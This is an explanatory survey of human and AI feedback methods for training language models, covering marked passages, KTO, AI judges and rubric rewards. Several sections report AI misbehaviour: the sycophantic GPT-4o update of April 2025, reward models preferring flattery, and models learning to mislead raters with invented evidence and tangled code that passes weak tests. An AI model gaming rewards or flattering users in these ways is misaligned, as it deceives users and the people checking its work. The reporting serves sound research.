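| Imitating 1,000 human answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| The same, then comparisons | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| The same, then marked passages | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These figures come from the three reward models, so they favour the method that trained against them. But people who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors with marked passages than with comparisons. They judged the marked-passage answers more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

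The result for overall quality was weaker. Raters preferred the model trained on marks for 30.5% of questions and the one trained on comparisons for 24.5%, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Still, a tie would be a respectable result for the marks, since the other model had been trained on this kind of judgement.

This may not have been a fair test of comparisons, however. The reward model trained on them agreed with raters on only 57.2% of new pairs, compared with 72.4% for InstructGPT's. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that overall judgements of long answers are ambiguous, and their completeness model did reach 70.9% on a narrower question. But the raters compared four answers that one small model had written from the same passages, so the answers were probably similar. Comparisons might work better with more varied answers.

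### From marks to a chain of revisions

CH-Wang and colleagues used marked passages to guide step-by-step revisions, without training any reward models. Their prompts required long, demanding answers that drew on a document, such as a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote two answers to each prompt. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list such as "it's too wordy", and then chose the better answer.

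The dataset is small, with 277 answers and 1,303 disliked passages, an average of 4.7 per answer. The same Llama model wrote the revisions, working from left to right. If an annotator disliked the greeting, the season and a repeated paragraph in the garlic answer, the first revision would drop the greeting, the next would also correct the season, and the last would also cut the repetition. This chain would yield three training pairs, one for each step. A program rejected chains in which a step changed too much.

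The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs, using DPO or a related method, whichever worked best for each kind. Four people then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The scores are Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 |
| Preferred answer over the other answer | 277 | 1465 |
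| First revision over the original | 277 | 1525 |
| Final revision over the original | 277 | 1612 |
| Each revision over the one before, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Each revision over the one before, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The lead of 169 points over ordinary comparisons means winning about 73% of the time. With so few judgements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 51% to 81%, but an AI judge that compared answers to 138 prompts found an even larger lead. The 22-point lead over full rewrites could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to revise step by step instead of having a model fix everything at once.

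Marking also added only 9% to annotators' time, presumably because they spent most of it reading. They took 419 seconds per pair of answers for a comparison alone and 455 seconds for the whole procedure.

The experiment didn't include a model trained on revisions that Llama made without seeing any marks. Scheurer and colleagues' test of rewriting without feedback suggests that some of the 169 points may come from the rewriting itself, which needs no annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried having a model supply the feedback.

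### Why marking has not become common

Lambert lists fine-grained feedback among the alternatives that researchers have explored less than comparisons, and says it gives a richer signal but makes data collection more complicated. The time raters need is the least convincing explanation for its neglect, at least for long answers. Both projects found that marking took about as long as comparing, because carefully comparing long answers is already slow. For short texts, such as Scheurer and colleagues' Reddit summaries, feedback takes more time relative to comparison.

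Raters disagree about which errors a text contains, as well as where each error begins. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared the errors that different people had marked in the same translations. Agreement was only 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though two marks counted as matching if they shared a single character, so people had often marked different errors altogether. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marking errors in summaries scored 0.28 to 0.34 on the same kind of scale, and 0.11 to 0.20 when they also had to name the same type of error.

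This disagreement may not harm training. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on exact boundaries, so they rounded every mark to a whole clause or sentence. Two raters then agreed on the relevance of 83% of clauses and the factual accuracy of 92% of sentences. In the revision method, the boundaries hardly matter because the model can edit beyond the marked words. If an annotator overlooks an error, the training data has one fewer pair, but the other pairs aren't affected.

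There is better evidence that narrow tasks are an obstacle. Wu and colleagues had raters judge short factual answers and gave them passages for checking the claims, along with a human-written answer. Both projects designed their error categories for one kind of task, and CH-Wang and colleagues expect that tutoring, advice or code would need new ones. If the categories are wrong, training on finer labels can work less well than training on overall scores. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, trained reward models for generated images on up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether an image was distorted. These models predicted people's overall satisfaction less well than one trained directly on satisfaction scores. Separate qualities helped in a controlled test where the researchers knew which ones mattered. A model had supplied the detailed labels, so the result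 may be weaker evidence about human labels.

Rewarding individual steps is similarly difficult with reasoning models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on it while developing its R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and they expected R1 to exploit a model trained to judge steps.

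Setting the weights by hand is also a burden, as the effect of changing w₁ shows. Wu and colleagues tried combinations until all three rewards rose together during training. A rater who picks the short garlic answer has already weighed relevance against completeness for that question, whereas fixed weights apply the same trade-off to every question. Meta accepted some of this burden when it gave Llama 2 a separate safety reward model, but it had only two scores to balance.

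Adding up small rewards also gives a model new ways to raise its score without improving its answers. With a weight of 0.5 on facts, every safe, obvious sentence adds half a point. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for the share of its claims that were correct. The model drifted towards vague or trivially true statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. When they gave a reward of 1 only to answers without any detected error, the score fell only to 53.9% and the model made slightly fewer false claims. The results show that rewarding correct claims this way can make answers worse, but they don't test sentence-by-sentence rewards, because both rewards were given once per answer.

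Another reason is that developers can get part of the benefit from comparisons they already have. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score each short phrase of an answer. They applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the average of the phrase scores, so raters only had to choose between whole answers. An update to an earlier paper, *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023), reports that scoring single tokens raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's Arena-Hard result to 49.3, from 36.6 with one reward per answer.

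These methods can't find an error that raters never noticed, but they deliver rewards earlier, which was the only advantage in the toxicity experiment. However, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy verdict among single tokens can amplify the noise. They divide it among sentences first, because people judge claims and instructions rather than isolated words.

Credit assignment matters most in long sessions, where an AI agent may handle many requests before anyone judges the outcome. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes labeling individual requests using users' replies to a coding assistant. A language model read each reply and decided whether the user was satisfied with the work, which produced 535,737 labels without paying anyone to mark passages. About three-quarters of the replies showed neither approval nor disapproval,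 and only 3.5% showed approval, since satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request. A model trained to favor the approved work and avoid the rejected work solved 59.8% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the sessions alike. The team didn't test these labels against ordinary comparisons.

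## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: what approval leaves out

Satisfied users of a coding assistant rarely say so, but ChatGPT's users can rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who asked the questions. In April 2025 OpenAI added them to the training of ChatGPT's main model, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. Part of the problem came from rating one answer at a time, but the rest also affects preference comparisons.

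### Four days in April

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

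OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who gets a friendly answer that gives the wrong season for planting garlic may click thumbs-up at once and discover the mistake only when the crop fails.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. It tunes its models against several reward signals at once, and the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed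 the clicks and kept everything else, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed. It also didn't explain what the main signal consisted of.

OpenAI's tests before release had gone well, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company trusted them over some expert testers who felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval with the same clicks that OpenAI had just added to training. It also recorded which of two answers users preferred side by side, but apparently those results didn't worry OpenAI either.

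Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over it, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early and to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first account of the update, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It didn't say it would stop training on users' feedback clicks.

### What a single click records

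A thumbs-up is a rating with only two levels, so it depends on how generous the user is and on what they asked. A comparison cancels both effects. Someone who asked for a birthday poem is probably more likely to click thumbs-up than someone who asked about a tax penalty, however good the two answers are. Users also decide whether to click at all.

Showing a rater two answers can also reveal an error, because the answers may contradict each other. If they give different seasons for growing garlic, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which. A user who sees only one friendly answer has no second answer to compare it with.

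Clicks do have one advantage over comparisons, because they can show whether an answer was acceptable, as Llama 2's safety labels also can. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Training without pairs

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so it can't learn from separate clicks. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can learn from them. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

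KTO starts from the same quantity as DPO, the change in an answer's log probability since training began. DPO compares this change with the one for the rejected answer. KTO compares it with a reference point, z:

s = β (log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − z)

loss for a liked answer = λ₁ / (1 + e^s)

loss for a disliked answer = λ₂ / (1 + e^(−s))

Here z is the model's average drift from its starting point. The researchers estimate it with little compute by matching prompts with answers to other prompts. If the model makes answers more likely indiscriminately, z also rises and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ correct for an imbalance between liked and disliked answers. With ten disliked answers for every liked one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ₁ 10 to 15 times as large as λ₂.

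A label that strongly contradicts the model has a large effect under the Bradley-Terry loss but almost none under the KTO loss. If a rater picks an answer that the model scores 4 points below its rival, the Bradley-Terry gradient is 0.98, close to its maximum. If a user likes an answer for which s is −4, the KTO gradient is only 0.018, compared with 0.25 when s is 0. The small gradient helps if the user clicked the wrong button and hurts if the model is wrong. The researchers expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent data and KTO on noisy data.

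Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one liked and one disliked answer. With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO when GPT-4 judged the results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of mathematics word problems, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO. The KTO figure was still 50.0% when training used only one answer from each pair. In another test, KTO beat DPO even after the researchers threw away 90% of the liked answers.

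The result was closer on the Open Assistant data, where KTO with a single answer per prompt beat the dataset's own answers 63.1% of the time and DPO with full pairs beat them 60.0% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. KTO used 72% less data than DPO.

These are good results for the training method, but they don't show that developers can stop collecting comparisons. Nearly every "liked" answer had beaten another answer to the same prompt, so the comparisons had removed the effects of the question and of how strict or generous the judge was. Real clicks would include both effects, and the researchers didn't test any.

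### Careless votes

ChatGPT also occasionally shows users two answers and asks which is better. The person who asked the question may know more about the subject than a hired rater. But nobody pays users to read carefully, and a company can't insert test questions with known answers into their conversations.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones pick at random:

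P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. Luck typically moves either count by only three or four, so 50 votes are usually enough to tell the two apart. An algorithm estimates every user's attentiveness from such counts, without reading the answers.

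Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, using a reward model to generate the attentive users' votes. They kept the most attentive 80% of users and trained a model on their votes with DPO. Its win rate against the untrained model was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the filter in three tests, and 1 point higher in the fourth. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference.

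The method detects inattention, but attentive users can still prefer flattery. If OpenAI had applied it in April 2025 with the new GPT-4o as the stronger model, users who enjoyed the flattery would have looked attentive, and those who kept choosing the old version would have looked careless. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, so the quality of the filter is limited by their judgement.

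### Do raters prefer agreement?

OpenAI blamed users' clicks, but Anthropic researchers had already found signs of the same preference in paid raters' comparisons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A simple model using these qualities predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that a reply would win. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances, though no single quality changed them by more than about 6 percentage points.

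A second experiment used 266 popular misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and one answer persuasively agreed while another corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because Sharma and colleagues had used another reward model to help pick each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts.

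Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so persuasive writing probably misled them more than flattery did.

As Claude 2 was trained against a reward model with reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, they found that two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so comparisons can't be the only cause.

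Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and later work separated this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

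| Comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was for agreement with users who were right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, much as ChatGPT's users do. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries and took part in a study of differing values, slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid claims. How a developer collects comparisons may therefore matter a good deal, though the datasets also differ in their questions and answers.

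Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Confidence hides mistakes

An answer can also win approval by sounding confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group check the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source material lowered it much less.

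The researchers then instructed models to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 of the results themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The scores were ratings, so they don't directly measure how people compare answers, though the raters saw two texts at a time.

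Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered a different prompt. Raters correctly called them irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although the mismatch had no bearing on whether their statements were true. The raters' general impression of a text seems to have influenced their other judgments. This effect could partly explain why correctness and helpfulness ratings were so similar in HelpSteer2.

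### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. Their models either answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for their choice, or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and the researchers knew which were correct. The table compares people's judgements of the models' work before and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both times.

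| Task and reward | Change in approval | Errors accepted before | Errors accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. They learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers about the stories. They also learned to write tangled programs that passed the few tests people ran.

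Much of this result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. For more than 85% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to identify the right answer. The reward model never saw the story. As a result, the language model had no way to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by being persuasive.

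Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories for both models, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training with the Chatbot Arena reward, compared with 50% for guessing. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain in the other two settings. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

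The evidence no longer supports Wen and colleagues' description of their setup as standard RLHF, but it does support the narrower claim that a model learns to persuade when its judge can't check the answer. In reply to the criticism, they argued that real raters often can't check it either. Few people could read one of these stories in three minutes, let alone verify an argument about it.

### Repairs

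Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, and they can work on the reward model as well as the raters. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same Claude 2 reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. Clearer instructions and closer supervision had also removed much of the preference OpenAI's early raters had for copied summaries.

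Expert raters should catch more errors, as Hosking and colleagues did when they checked the texts themselves. But experts cost more and need time. Wen and colleagues' programmers were experienced in Python and could run any tests they liked, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Checking tools, such as WebGPT's references or the critiques that helped OpenAI's raters find flaws, help only as long as the model hasn't learned to write flawed answers that get past them.

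Length and style are easier to correct because a computer can measure them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for recurring differences between the answers in seven datasets, after removing most questions with objectively correct answers. They estimated how much each difference mattered between answers of equal length:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × feature + c × length difference)))

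On Chatbot Arena, using headings, lists and bold type correlated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusing the request correlated with one 31 points lower. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question correlated with a win rate 14 points lower. Controlling for length also removes credit for useful detail along with credit for padding. An answer about garlic, for example, may be longer because it includes the planting depth.

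Developers can also correct the labels, though someone must first decide which ones are wrong. Movva and colleagues relabelled Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals, and the safety result on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

### What "hard to beat" measures

Suppose one training method always produces the short, correct answer about garlic, and another always produces the friendly one with the wrong season. If 40% of raters notice the mistake and choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the friendlier one, the second method wins 60% of the time. Collecting more votes makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the raters who missed the mistake.

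A reward model that predicts such votes more accurately may only be better at predicting people's mistakes. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models extra information about each answer, such as its length and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score on Anthropic's comparisons rose from below 0.74 to 0.84. The higher score means the models predicted people's choices better, but it doesn't show whether those choices were right.

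The same circularity affects much of the case for comparisons. InstructGPT's 73.4% and WebGPT's 56% both come from asking people which answers they preferred. When a model trained on comparisons beats one trained on something richer in a test like this, the safest conclusion is that people are more likely to choose its answers after a few minutes' reading. That may be enough for a poem or a birthday message, but not for medical advice.

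Tests that use a standard other than approval can rank models differently. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on marked passages made fewer factual errors than one trained on comparisons, but raters didn't clearly prefer either model overall.

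## AI judges and rubrics in place of human raters, 2022 to 2026

A developer who doubts that human raters will notice factual errors in a friendly answer can replace either the raters or the comparisons. In the first case, a language model picks the better of two answers, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. In the second, the developer rewards each answer for passing a test or meeting a list of criteria. Success with one of these changes is little evidence that the other will work. AI comparisons have matched human ones in direct tests at about a tenth of the price. Rewards without comparisons suit problems where a program can check the answer, but on open-ended questions, methods that use criteria often still depend on comparisons.

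### AI comparisons of harmlessness

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model in place of human raters to judge harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The human raters made 135,296 comparisons and the model made 182,831. The only human guidance for the model's comparisons was a set of 16 written principles and a few worked examples.

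An assistant first answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. This model wrote two new answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and chose the less harmful answer. The researchers trained one reward model on both these choices and the human ones.

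The feedback model's choices were probabilities, which the researchers used directly as labels. If it gives answer A a 60% chance of being the better one, the loss is

loss = −0.6 log P(A beats B) − 0.4 log P(B beats A)

When the label gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, the loss is lowest when A's score leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When the label simply marks A as better, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Training on probabilities worked much better than rounding every label to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

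Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the instructions had changed as well as the judge. The human comparisons of harmlessness came from Anthropic's earlier project, where crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the assistant's objections. The older assistant was therefore trained on one standard and tested on another, so the experiment doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do. It does show that a developer can change an assistant's behaviour by rewriting a few sentences instead of buying new comparisons.

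AI labels didn't prevent over-optimization either. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users or gave them stock reassurances that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran a more direct test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had the PaLM 2 model relabel OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. The researchers then trained separate reward models on the human and AI labels, tuned a small version of PaLM 2 against each, and had people judge the results.

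| Measure | Before tuning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the model before tuning | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpfulness: win rate against the model before tuning | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness: share of answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two tuned models directly, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Correcting for length changed these figures to 47% and 50%. The correction also cut both models' lead over the starting model on summaries by about half, because both had learned to write longer summaries.

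Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The first figure uses OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, and the second uses the rates of a Google annotation service. Neither includes the cost of setting up the labelling, and expert raters would cost more. The difference is about tenfold, so AI labels would still be cheaper even if these estimates were well off.

The AI labels produced an equally good model even though the reward model trained on them predicted human choices less accurately. On new pairs of summaries, it agreed with raters 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the reward model trained on human labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Some of the extra accuracy may have come from learning raters' quirks, which wouldn't make an assistant better. Lee and colleagues concluded, as Malik and colleagues later did, that a reward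 model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training.

In one experiment, a small version of PaLM 2 rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during tuning instead of comparing pairs of answers. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model tuned in the usual way, with a reward model trained on comparisons by the same version of PaLM 2. One possible explanation is that a single, unchanging model should have much less of the inconsistency that led OpenAI to give up on human ratings. Another is that PaLM 2 judged the latest answers directly, whereas the reward model had learned from older ones. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

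### How many human labels are still needed

Lee and colleagues gained nothing from pooling AI and human labels for the summaries, even though the mix could in principle combine the low cost of AI labels with the reliability of human ones. The model trained on both kinds beat the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

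One reason pooling can fail is that AI labels are, as *ABC-Align* (2026) puts it, "systematically—not randomly—wrong". A careless rater's mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but if an AI judge always favours the friendlier answer, even when it is worse, collecting more of its labels doesn't correct the error.

Statisticians can correct for this with a small set of pairs that people have also judged. Suppose an AI judge picks the friendlier answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 further pairs, the AI judge picks it 72% of the time and people pick it 57% of the time. The AI judge's rate is about 15 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for people is 70 − 15 = 55%. This is lower than 57% because the AI judge's rate was also 2 points higher on the small sample, which indicates that those pairs happened to favour friendly answers slightly. *A Statistical Framework for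 Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) corrects for the judge's bias when training on preferences, and reports better results than simply mixing the AI and human labels.

Another approach is to have humans label the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs on which the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o or barely agreed. If GPT-4o prefers the long garlic answer but a reward model trained on all of GPT-4o's other choices scores the short one higher, the label is suspect. They replaced suspect labels with human ones, gave those extra weight, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. They then used the reward model to relabel the whole dataset and trained a language model on it with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet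 preferred each model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

| Source of labels | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels for only 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries were enough to match or beat a full set of human labels. Without any human labels, the reward model's accuracy on the conversations barely changed over five rounds of retraining, ending at 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when human labels were used.

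These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The final reward model agreed with 91.8% of the held-out labels for Anthropic's conversations, whereas Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained entirely on human labels from the same source, reached only 72% to 76%. The test labels must have been much more consistent than crowdworkers' ordinary choices. If the labels used to correct GPT-4o were equally consistent, each one would have been more useful than a real rater's.

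In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested what people add when a developer already has millions of public comparisons of uncertain quality. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone decided which extra pairs to keep, and by 2.3 points when people decided. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already judged recovered 0.9 points of the difference.

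A second experiment suggests why people helped. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in an ordinary comparison, raised the score by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, they raised it by 1.1 points. When they also had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run, they raised it by 3.2 points. The three groups of pairs could have differed by up to 0.6 points regardless of the method, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. Careful checking seems to have mattered more than having a person make the choice. AI judges with the same tools might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test that.

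After these experiments, the Skywork team used human-verified examples to guide language models and reward models in labelling the rest of the data, with no further human labels, and kept 26 million pairs. Most of the labelling no longer involved people, but each label was still a choice between two answers. The team trained its reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. One with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.7% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2.

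### Rewards that a program can check

For some prompts, developers can create comparisons without a judge. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence has to start with the letter g. A developer can ask a model for the poem with and without that rule and label the version written with the rule as the winner. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer.

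Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also removes the comparison. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. There is no reward model, so a confident tone can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The GRPO algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58.

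The weak point is the checker. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write tangled programs when they were rewarded for passing two easy tests. A program that checks for the right month to plant garlic can't measure whether the advice is clear, or whether it leaves out something a beginner needs.

Even models trained on comparisons to judge answers seem weaker where correctness is hard to see. On JudgeBench, a test built from difficult questions, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model picked the better answer for 78.6% of the coding pairs and 75.5% of the reasoning pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 100% and 89.8% on those pairs at its highest setting. But on the knowledge questions, the Skywork model scored 76.6% and o3-mini scored 67.5%.

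### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Rubrics extend this idea to questions without a single right answer. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria, and an AI judge checks the answer against each one. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, then with three criteria

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The table scores the two garlic answers and a third that gives both the right season and the planting depth but takes three paragraphs.

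| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Friendly answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right season | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the planting depth | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has at most three sentences | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Unlike a comparison, the score has a fixed meaning and shows where an answer fell short. But someone has to choose the weights, as in Wu and colleagues' work with marked passages. If brevity had a weight of 4, the short answer would win by 0.75 to 0.67. The friendly answer also earns 0.3 for saying how deep to plant, even though it tells the gardener to plant at the wrong time of year.

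Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores for reinforcement learning in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a method using a simpler AI judge that gave each answer one overall rating. That is good evidence for splitting an AI judge's rating into criteria, but the baseline wasn't a reward model trained on human comparisons. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, written by doctors, so the test resembles the training.

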